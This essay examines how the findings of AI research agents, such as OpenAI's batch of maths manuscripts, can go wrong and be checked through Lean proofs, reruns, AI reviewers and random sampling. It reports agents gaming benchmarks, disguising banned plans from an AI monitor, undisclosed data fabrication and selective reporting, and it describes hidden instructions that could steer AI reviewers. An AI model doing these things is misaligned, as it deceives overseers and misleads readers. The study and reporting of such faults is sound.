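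Townsend thinks OpenAI should have released the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This would have been stricter than AGMAI's advice, which allowed unformalised papers if the laboratory labelled them clearly. It would also have held back the three manuscripts that were later withdrawn, since, as thezvi notes, none of them had Lean proofs. But it would have delayed more than half of the results, some of which might have been correct and useful.

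OpenAI keeps a change history in the repository, and Tom's Hardware credits the company with making it clearer where the mistakes were. Infobae's 29 November overview still listed only three withdrawn papers. The low number is encouraging, but it may be because most of the manuscripts have had few readers.

### Admirers and critics

Many of the admirers were mathematicians. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the zeta function result would have received an "instant Fields Medal". Michael Douglas of Harvard University told Scientific American that the day marked a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose wife had spent many years on one of the problems, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history.

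thezvi argues that the proofs must be fairly reliable, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if mistakes were common. This is a reasonable argument for the famous results, which specialists rushed to read. It is much weaker for an obscure result that perhaps a dozen people could follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

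Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would let others see where it is weak. AGMAI had asked only how many such problems there were and how the company chose its problems.

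Sutherland is more doubtful about the claim that a single agent answering one prompt produced most of the solutions. According to Engadget, he told Scientific American that people should treat it as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the work. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but nobody can judge how capable the model is, or how much help it had, without a fuller record of how the work was produced than OpenAI published.

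Readers disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he saw cited other authors better than before.

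Even finding the relevant papers could be difficult. OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that just going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming.

Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics issued a statement objecting to it as a whole. The association said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that publishing over 700 files at once demonstrated power, not scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Indian Express reports that the association has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. They would probably have opposed even a flawless release, so their statement is poor evidence about the quality of the papers.

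But their complaint about human understanding has wider support. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the statement. Tao has observed that the results were leading to far fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs do. A human author usually spends months explaining a major result to colleagues. Nobody could do this for 372 families of results, which is why AGMAI wanted the laboratory to pay for the work.

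Tom's Hardware reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University fears the release will lead mathematicians to share fewer ideas and less unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that it had wiped out the research programmes of many people early in their careers. Better proofreading would not have prevented this, since a correct proof can also end someone's project.

OpenAI replied to some of these criticisms. It had warned from the start that the results were at different stages of verification and that unformalised ones might contain errors. Dan Roberts, a research leader at the company, said it would keep adding formal proofs and any corrections. Fakti reports that OpenAI welcomes peer review and will withdraw manuscripts it cannot repair. The company also promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased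 AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI may use channels besides GitHub.

The warning was honest, and a reader who wants a correct proof is better off with a labelled draft than with nothing. But OpenAI left most of the checking to outsiders, and a promise to do better next time does not help the people reading this batch. AGMAI had specifically asked laboratories to do the literature search and the rewriting themselves, because models make both much easier.

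### A result held back

OpenAI handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced three more solutions and published the model's output for two of them. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of modern physics. The company said its model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning it has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

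Critics of the October batch had asked for more checking before publication, and this result received some. It still caused a dispute, because OpenAI had announced it before anyone outside could examine it. The committee released the Lean code first, in November, and only then could Peter Woit of Columbia University compare the result with OpenAI's description. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that the official statement of the prize problem excludes the weak kind of existence proof the model had produced, and that the company's claim to have solved part of the problem was therefore misleading.

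Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. Keeping the long manuscript secret no longer achieved much, and the committee released it after what it called "a good deal of controversy". It defended the delay by saying that it had neither expected nor requested such an important claim, and felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had protected a misleading claim from challenge.

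The committee reasonably wanted to check the proof, but OpenAI could have waited for the result of that check before telling the public. An organisation that delays publishing a finding so it can be reviewed should also delay announcing it.

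## How often are research agents' findings wrong, and in what ways?

Nobody has measured how often AI research agents are wrong in general. The existing studies each cover a few systems on one kind of task, and they count different things as errors. Between them they document six ways in which a finding can fail:

- the claim is false
- the claim is true, but somebody had already published it
- the agent got a good score by exploiting the scoring
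- the paper reports favourable results and leaves out the others
- a reference points to a work that does not exist
- the conclusion goes further than the data.

A reviewer who checked only whether the main claim was true could miss most of these.

### False claims

OpenAI had taken back a mathematical claim before its three withdrawals in October, which resulted from a sign error. On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI developers the First Proof challenge. They posted ten problems from their own research and withheld the proofs for nine days. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the organisers also tried the problems on AI models themselves. The models produced a confident proof of every problem, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two problems.

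OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist first said that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company thought at least five had a high chance of being correct, and several others were still under review. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it had concluded that its proof of the second problem was wrong.

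Five out of ten is OpenAI's own estimate, because the organisers did not grade the first batch (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). OpenAI's staff also helped the model, which might have done worse alone. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

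The organisers ran the second batch as a formal benchmark between March and June. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the referees' reports to test automatic checkers. It left out one system because each of that system's proofs contained so many errors, a difference that an average over all four would hide.

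In experimental work, agents can make false claims about their methods. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a test of agents that write machine-learning papers, includes a category for techniques that a paper describes but the agent never implemented. For example, an agent might write that its method uses reinforcement learning when it doesn't. Readers can't find this kind of error without the code, whereas a mathematician can find a false step in a proof by reading it.

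### True, but already known

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who keeps a public list of many Erdős problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post.

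The model's search was still useful, because a problem can stay marked as open on Bloom's list for years when its solution is in an old paper that few people remember. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, accurately describes the work as locating published solutions to ten problems. It also lists ten other problems for which the model found partial progress in the literature.

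The mathematician Mark Sellke said only that the problems were "listed as open", but Weil changed this to "previously unsolved". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of presenting answers from the internet as its own. The mistake was in the announcement, so a reviewer who checked only the model's output would not have caught it.

Agents can also prove a result without knowing that someone has already proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333 on Christmas morning in 2025. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto said this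 was the second time he had made the mistake.

In January 2026, an AI system solved Problem 397, which turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Formal verification would not have revealed the earlier source.

In one project, roughly two-thirds of the reported results were already in the literature. A team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to examine 700 problems that Bloom's list marked as open, and reported results on 13. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. The team looked for earlier solutions and reported the old ones as old. Many developers may not do this, since Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 research systems they examined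 came with any description of how to check novelty.

### Results that exploit the scoring

An agent that works towards a score may find ways to raise it without doing better research. The clearest figures come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests.

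Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated the same steps many times:

1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, and chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards.
3. One AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another checked that the code matched the paper.
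4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

The researchers then tested the leading methods in ways the agents had not been able to practise for. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods helped in almost every case. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

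The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed any. The comparison was uneven because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was also partly luck, since it was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

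In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The trained model scored 65% in the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that score, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would give it a higher score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the benchmark. In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three because of the cheating, through a lucky rerun of a model that already worked. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods as a main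 result.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because an AI monitor did the first search and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the confirming model may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

Much alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing but systematically flawed work on such questions, even if they are not trying to sabotage anything. If neither people nor other agents noticed the errors, developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe. This remains an argument because nobody can measure the rate of errors that everyone has missed, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2.4% figure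 to research that is harder to score.

### Selective reporting

Machine-learning researchers normally compare methods on training and validation data, then measure the chosen method once on a separate test set. If they instead try many methods and report the one with the best test score, that score will overestimate the method's performance.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use test scores to choose between studies. They invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have seen it before. Each system had to choose the best of five candidate studies. In half of the trials, the researchers reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score.

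When the test scores were reordered, The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% with the scores in their original order. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The test scores therefore influenced which study each system would report, and a reader of the finished paper would not see the rejected ones.

The systems also changed the data, sometimes without disclosing it. In some experiments, Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data, so scores on that data should have been at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs after using only part of the data or making up an easier dataset, and its papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs and did not disclose the change in either.

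Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data or deliberately picked a flattering measure. In its logs, Agent Laboratory explained that it had made up a dataset to save time. These faults look more like careless shortcuts than attempts to deceive, but they mislead the reader just as much. They are also hard to spot from the paper alone. An AI auditor that read only the papers judged correctly whether a fault was present 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was correct 74% of the time.

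### Invented references

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was a conference for papers with an AI system as first author. Its organisers describe the results in Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 253 complete submissions and ran an automated web search for every reference. Of these submissions, 142 (56%) had at least one reference that the search could not match to a real work.

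Some of those references may exist, since an automated search can miss an obscure paper. But several human co-authors also complained that models invented references and overstated weak results.

The conference's AI reviewers found other errors that a careful author would have caught. One paper contradicted itself about which gene was the best predictor of a disease's course. Another gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

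Papers that people submit to ordinary journals have the same problem, though far less often. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, which appeared as a letter in The Lancet. They found at least one invented reference in:

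- one in 2,828 papers from 2023
- one in 458 papers from 2025
- one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026.

These figures come mostly from human-submitted papers, so they are not an error rate for research agents. The increase probably comes from authors who used AI tools and did not check the references.

The real numbers may be higher, because the team checked how many of the flagged references were fake but not how many fakes it had missed, according to the letter quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Topaz told ThePrint that journals had not corrected 98.4% of the flagged papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, review articles were the worst affected, which matters because researchers use them to find other work.

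Computer scientists also publish papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in almost 300 of more than 17,000 papers from three language technology conference series in 2024 and 2025. That is under 2%, but half of the cases came from the most recent conference.

The Agents4Science conference flagged any reference without a match, while Topaz's team tried to separate invented references from badly formatted ones. The two rates, 56% of Agents4Science papers and one in 277 biomedical papers, therefore don't show that agents are 150 times worse.

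### Conclusions stronger than the data

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (mid-2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' work as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

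The lower-scoring paper concerned AI models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a way to detect when new data differed from what was expected. It tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

An AI reviewer had already told the agent that six failed measures did not prove its point. In both projects, the agents responded to such criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than by running the better experiments they needed. Both projects finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

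The agents did much of the other work well, including reviewing the literature, repairing faults in their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

To check that the result did not depend on one model, the researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol. It used more realistic data but again ran experiments too small to support a firm conclusion. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

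The reviewers rejected both papers, but this does not mean that the error rate is 100%. A rejected paper can contain correct results, and the reviewers found some minor results of interest. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They published the reviews, and logs where they could, so that others can judge.

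### Why there is no single error rate

"Wrong" means different things in different fields. A mathematical proof either works or has a gap, but a machine-learning paper gets a rating, which experts often disagree about. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Even in mathematics, a test may cover only part of the work. *First Proof* (2026) tests only the last stage, after somebody has found the right question and stated it precisely.

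Most published results are also selectively reported. A developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only those that are accepted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by choosing 68 open problems in advance, allowing $300 for each, and requiring formal verification of every solution. A Google DeepMind team that reported its failures solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. But an unsolved problem is not a false finding. Findings from an agent that reports nothing when it has no proof are much safer to publish than findings from one that always produces an answer, even if both solve the same number of problems.

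Counts of wrong findings leave out papers that nobody checks. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

Few studies test people on the same task under the same conditions. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether an agent's error rate is unusual. People also invent references, overstate results and prove things that others have already proved.

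Finally, the models change faster than researchers can study them. Luo and colleagues used systems that relied on 2025 models, and Kirgis and colleagues already plan to repeat their work with newer ones. In mathematics, a few months made a large difference. In May 2026, three months after its mistake in First Proof, OpenAI published a counterexample to a famous 1946 conjecture by Erdős. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a paper released with it, and Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to one of the field's best journals without hesitation. A releasing authority should therefore not rely on an error rate measured on an older model, although one success doesn't establish that the newer rate is low.

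## How can findings be checked when there are too many to read?

If an expert needed ten hours to check each mathematics manuscript, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take 7,220 hours, or about four and a half years for one person working 1,600 hours a year. The ten-hour figure is illustrative, and some proofs take far longer. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, but could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

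An organisation with more findings than its reviewers can read has to use checks that take less work on most of them and save its experts for the questions only they can answer, though each check misses some problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Gaps and false steps in a proof | A formal statement that differs from the claim; missing credit |
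| Re-running code from a clean state | Missing files, undocumented steps, numbers the code does not produce | Mistakes that recur on every run |
| Independent replication | Errors in one team's method, code or data | Errors that both teams make |
| Review by another AI model | Inconsistent numbers and equations | Lack of novelty; faults that both models overlook |
| Expert review of a random sample | A high fault rate in the batch | Individual faults outside the sample |

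### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel. The kernel can have bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Lean's kernel can check proofs too long for any person to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

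But the kernel only verifies the statement written in the file. Course notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, show how this can mislead. In their example, someone who wants to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd submits a theorem called "primes_are_odd", which actually states that every prime equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement has no counterexamples and Lean accepts it.

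A person has to inspect the statement being proved and the axioms (the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof). The axioms are easy to check. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to print the list of axioms behind a proof, which helps them tell a complete proof from a conditional one. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so if the list contains another, the author may have assumed the hard part instead of proving it.

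Comparing the statement with the claim is much harder. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe several ways in which the two can differ:

- The statement puts its conditions in the wrong order. In Hales's work on sphere packing, one bound used a constant that could change from one packing to another, although the intended theorem needed a single constant for all of them.
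- The statement covers fewer cases than the claim.
- The file defines a standard term in its own way.
- The author proves a more convenient version of the problem and argues only informally that it is equivalent to the original.

The reviewer should also compare the Lean proof with the written paper. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge did this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, mathematicians who studied the paper were studying a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

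Software can reduce how much reviewers have to read. AGMAI asks laboratories to supply a "challenge file" for Comparator, a program that checks whether a submitted proof establishes a given statement. The challenge file contains the statement without its proof, so the reviewer can read that short file and let Comparator check the long proof.

Writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous job. OpenAI's May 2026 proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It was that long mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain, so the Lean version had to prove the theorem from first principles. Requiring a Lean version of every proof before release could hold back a short, sound paper for this reason alone.

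### Ten certificates and nine mathematicians

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten of the results it published in August 2026. The project's records list no unproved steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Kallel and El Louadi, a strategy consultant and a business-school academic, measured how much a person would still have to read. They found that the statements took up 55.6 kilobytes, about 1/379 the size of the proofs, which took up 20.6 megabytes.

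Those few pages were difficult, however. The files introduced 218 definitions, often for notions that Lean's shared library already defined. One result concerned the closest vector problem, which matters to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Its statement came with 40 local definitions, including a model of a computer. A reviewer had to decide whether each definition matched what specialists in the field mean by the term.

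OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. The project's records describe them as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had checked the statements. They concede that someone may have done so without recording it.

One of the ten results was soon disputed. Connes's rigidity conjecture holds that, for one class of groups (mathematical descriptions of symmetry), a certain algebraic object identifies the group it came from. OpenAI's model presented groups as counterexamples. Within a day, someone published a critique arguing that these groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others noticed that the critique seemed to be machine-written and that its author's institution might exist only as a website. The question was still open four weeks later.

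The formal statement included the disputed condition and defined it in the standard way. This counts against the critique, because the kernel had checked the condition for the groups in the file. But a specialist still had to confirm that the other definitions matched Connes's question. The statement was 223 lines long, and Kallel and El Louadi found no public record that a qualified person had read it and explained what it meant.

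The unit-distance result of May 2026 had a smoother reception. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows like *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. The model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε such pairs, for a fixed positive ε.

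OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine of them then published their own version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They did more than confirm the result:

- They simplified the argument. The model had used many prime numbers with a special property, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough.
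- They calculated a value for ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is minute, but the conjecture fails if ε has any fixed positive value.
- They traced the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians and identified what was new.

A Lean certificate would not have supplied any of this. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that experts who can judge what a result means are now scarcer than proofs. Their comparison rests on two releases by one company, and it isn't quite fair to the second, because the mathematicians in May started work before the announcement, while outsiders first saw the August results when they were released. An organisation can copy the May arrangement by finding expert readers before it sets a release date.

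### Running the work again

No kernel can check an experiment. The nearest equivalent is to run the code again from a clean state, on a machine that holds nothing except the files intended for release. The reviewer proceeds as follows:

1. Install the software versions listed in the provenance record.
2. Fetch the data and confirm that nobody has changed it since the original run.
3. Run the whole analysis with the recorded random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.
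4. Compare the output with every figure and table in the paper.
5. Repeat the run with other seeds to see whether the result depended on luck.

An agent that has worked for several days may have left behind a file or changed a setting that its paper does not mention. Rerunning the code in a clean environment will expose this, as well as any numbers the agent made up. It will not expose a programming mistake, because the rerun repeats it. It also will not show that the agent tried 150 methods and reported only the best, so the reviewer needs the logs of the rejected runs too.

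Agents can repeat their own runs, but this isn't an outside check. Ding and colleagues identified nine research systems that feed results back into further rounds of work. Seven relied on mechanical re-runs, and only one had external validation inside the loop. That system predates agents based on language models.

In independent replication, another team tries to reach the same result with its own code, data or equipment, so it may avoid a mistake that a re-run would repeat. This matters most in laboratory science. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had identified the compounds correctly, and running its software again could not have settled the question.

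AI agents reduce the work needed for some kinds of replication. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tested a system that coordinates many agents on the unit-distance problem after OpenAI announced its solution. The system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. This is encouraging evidence for the approach, but nobody has verified the draft, so it is not a second proof.

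In the Connes dispute, at least three counterexamples from different laboratories were circulating within weeks. Such agreement makes the conclusion more likely, but somebody still has to check at least one of the arguments. A failed attempt to reach the same result proves even less. Epoch AI gave the same hard problems to a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra several times. The model solved one problem in two of four attempts and two others in one of three attempts each, and every solution passed a Lean check. If Epoch AI had stopped after one failure, it might have doubted a correct result.

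### Review by other AI models

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was accurate. An AI model could still judge the match well without proving it, as a person does, but its accuracy would have to be measured.

In Stanford University's *Exploring AI’s growing role in scientific peer review*, James Zou, a computer scientist who helped organise the Agents4Science conference, says AI reviewers are best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that differs from the text. He finds them weaker at judging novelty and significance, and says they sometimes come close to flattery. In a randomised experiment covering about 20,000 reviews, Zou and his collaborators gave human reviewers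 AI feedback, and the reviews improved. This is evidence for using AI to help reviewers, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could replace them.

The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was right 74% of the time when it had the logs and code. If it were equally accurate on sound and faulty papers, and 50 of 1,000 papers were faulty, it would flag 37 faulty papers and 247 sound ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. Of the 716 papers it passed, 13 would be faulty, or just under 2%. The audit is useful for deciding which papers people should read first, but it makes too many errors to decide what to publish.

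A single opinion from a chatbot is even weaker evidence. Information Age's contributor asked ChatGPT about a prominent result in OpenAI's October release, and ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". Nobody can tell whether that is a reason to worry without knowing how often ChatGPT says the same about correct proofs.

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author is likely to miss the same errors. Ding and colleagues cite an early example from chemistry, in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. A model from another developer is a better choice, though it may have learned the same mistakes from the same literature. An organisation can test its AI reviewer by planting known errors in sound papers and counting how many it finds.

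Papers can also contain hidden instructions. An author might write "recommend this paper" in white text on a white page, where a person won't see it but a model that reads the file will. A research agent could do the same if it benefited from a favourable review, or could copy such text from a website by accident. In the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents tried to disguise banned plans from an AI monitor. The reviewing model should therefore receive only the text a human reader would see, and should not be able to approve a release.

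### What a random sample can show

A few experts can put a likely upper limit on the fault rate in a large batch by reviewing a random sample. Suppose 5% of the findings are faulty. The chance that 59 findings drawn at random are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. If experts review 59 findings and see no faults, they have good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%, because a worse batch would pass this test less than about one time in 20. At ten hours per finding, the review takes 590 hours instead of 7,220 for the whole batch.

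The experts have not cleared the papers they did not review. In a batch of 722, a fault rate of 5% would mean about 36 faulty manuscripts. To support a rate below 1%, the experts would need 299 clean reviews. If they find one fault among the 59 papers they review, they can only support a rate below about 8%.

The sample of papers to check has to be random. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts because they were in his own field, so his experience can't represent the whole batch. Papers without Lean proofs are also better sampled separately, because the formally verified papers could otherwise make the rest look more reliable than they are.

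Reviewers also miss faults. If they notice only half, a batch in which 5% of papers are faulty will look like one with 2.5%. They would then find no faults in a sample of 59 papers about 22% of the time, and would need to review 119 without finding a fault to support the same conclusion. The planted errors used to test an AI reviewer can also show how many faults human reviewers miss.

Results that depend on each other cause a different problem. Suppose one paper in a batch of 722 contains a false step, and 20 other papers rely on it. All 21 are unsound, but the mistake is visible in only one. Reviewers who take the earlier paper for granted have about an 8% chance of catching the mistake, because that paper must be among the 59 they sample. If they trace every argument back to its source, any of the 21 will lead them to the mistake, and the chance rises to about 84%. The sign error that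 forced OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts had spread this way. It is therefore worth listing which papers rely on which before drawing a sample.

### Deciding what gets a full review

Experts should begin with the findings that would do the most damage if they were wrong, especially if others will rely on them soon. A releasing authority can sort a batch into three groups:

- Findings that need full expert review before release. These include claims that affect health, safety or security, results that much of the batch depends on, and anything the organisation plans to announce. Kallel and El Louadi would put claims about the strength of encryption here, even if they come with a Lean certificate.
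- Findings to release with a label that says they are unverified. A mistake in one of these should cost little, the finding should have passed the cheap checks, and outsiders should have the files they need to test it.
- Findings to keep inside for now. Some have failed a check or lack a provenance record, and others rest on a result that is itself awaiting review. The releasing authority should set a date to look at them again, so that a delay doesn't become a quiet refusal.

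A useful label tells readers which checks a finding has passed. Kallel and El Louadi propose four levels for formal proofs:

1. The kernel has checked the proof.
2. The author has also put the statement in a separate file for others to audit.
3. A named expert has compared the statement with the claim.
4. The expert has also published the reasons for thinking that they match.

They place OpenAI's August results at the second level. The unit-distance result in effect reached the fourth, because the mathematicians published an argument that others could read. Similar labels for experiments could distinguish between code that nobody has re-run, a successful clean run, and a replication by another team.

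Each finding needs its own label. OpenAI's general warning about unformalised results applied to more than half of the main results in October, so it did little to help readers decide which ones to doubt. The label should also include the version the reviewer saw, because a check of the first version may not apply to a corrected one.

In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians conclude that authors remain responsible for their claims even after formal or AI-based checking.

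### Do labelled raw results do any harm?

OpenAI described its October manuscripts as raw research data. A defender of such releases could say that readers can ignore them, and that a specialist may find something valuable months earlier than if the company had waited. If the company keeps its results secret, people may also work during those months on a problem that a model has already solved.

Readers have to do some work before they can ignore a paper. If 40 specialists each spend three hours finding out whether a manuscript is worth their attention, they spend 120 hours in total, when the publisher could have spent ten hours once and told them all. In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, a reader describes scrolling through long lists of OpenAI's papers, discovering that they were only a fraction of the total, and wondering why nobody had asked the model to organise them.

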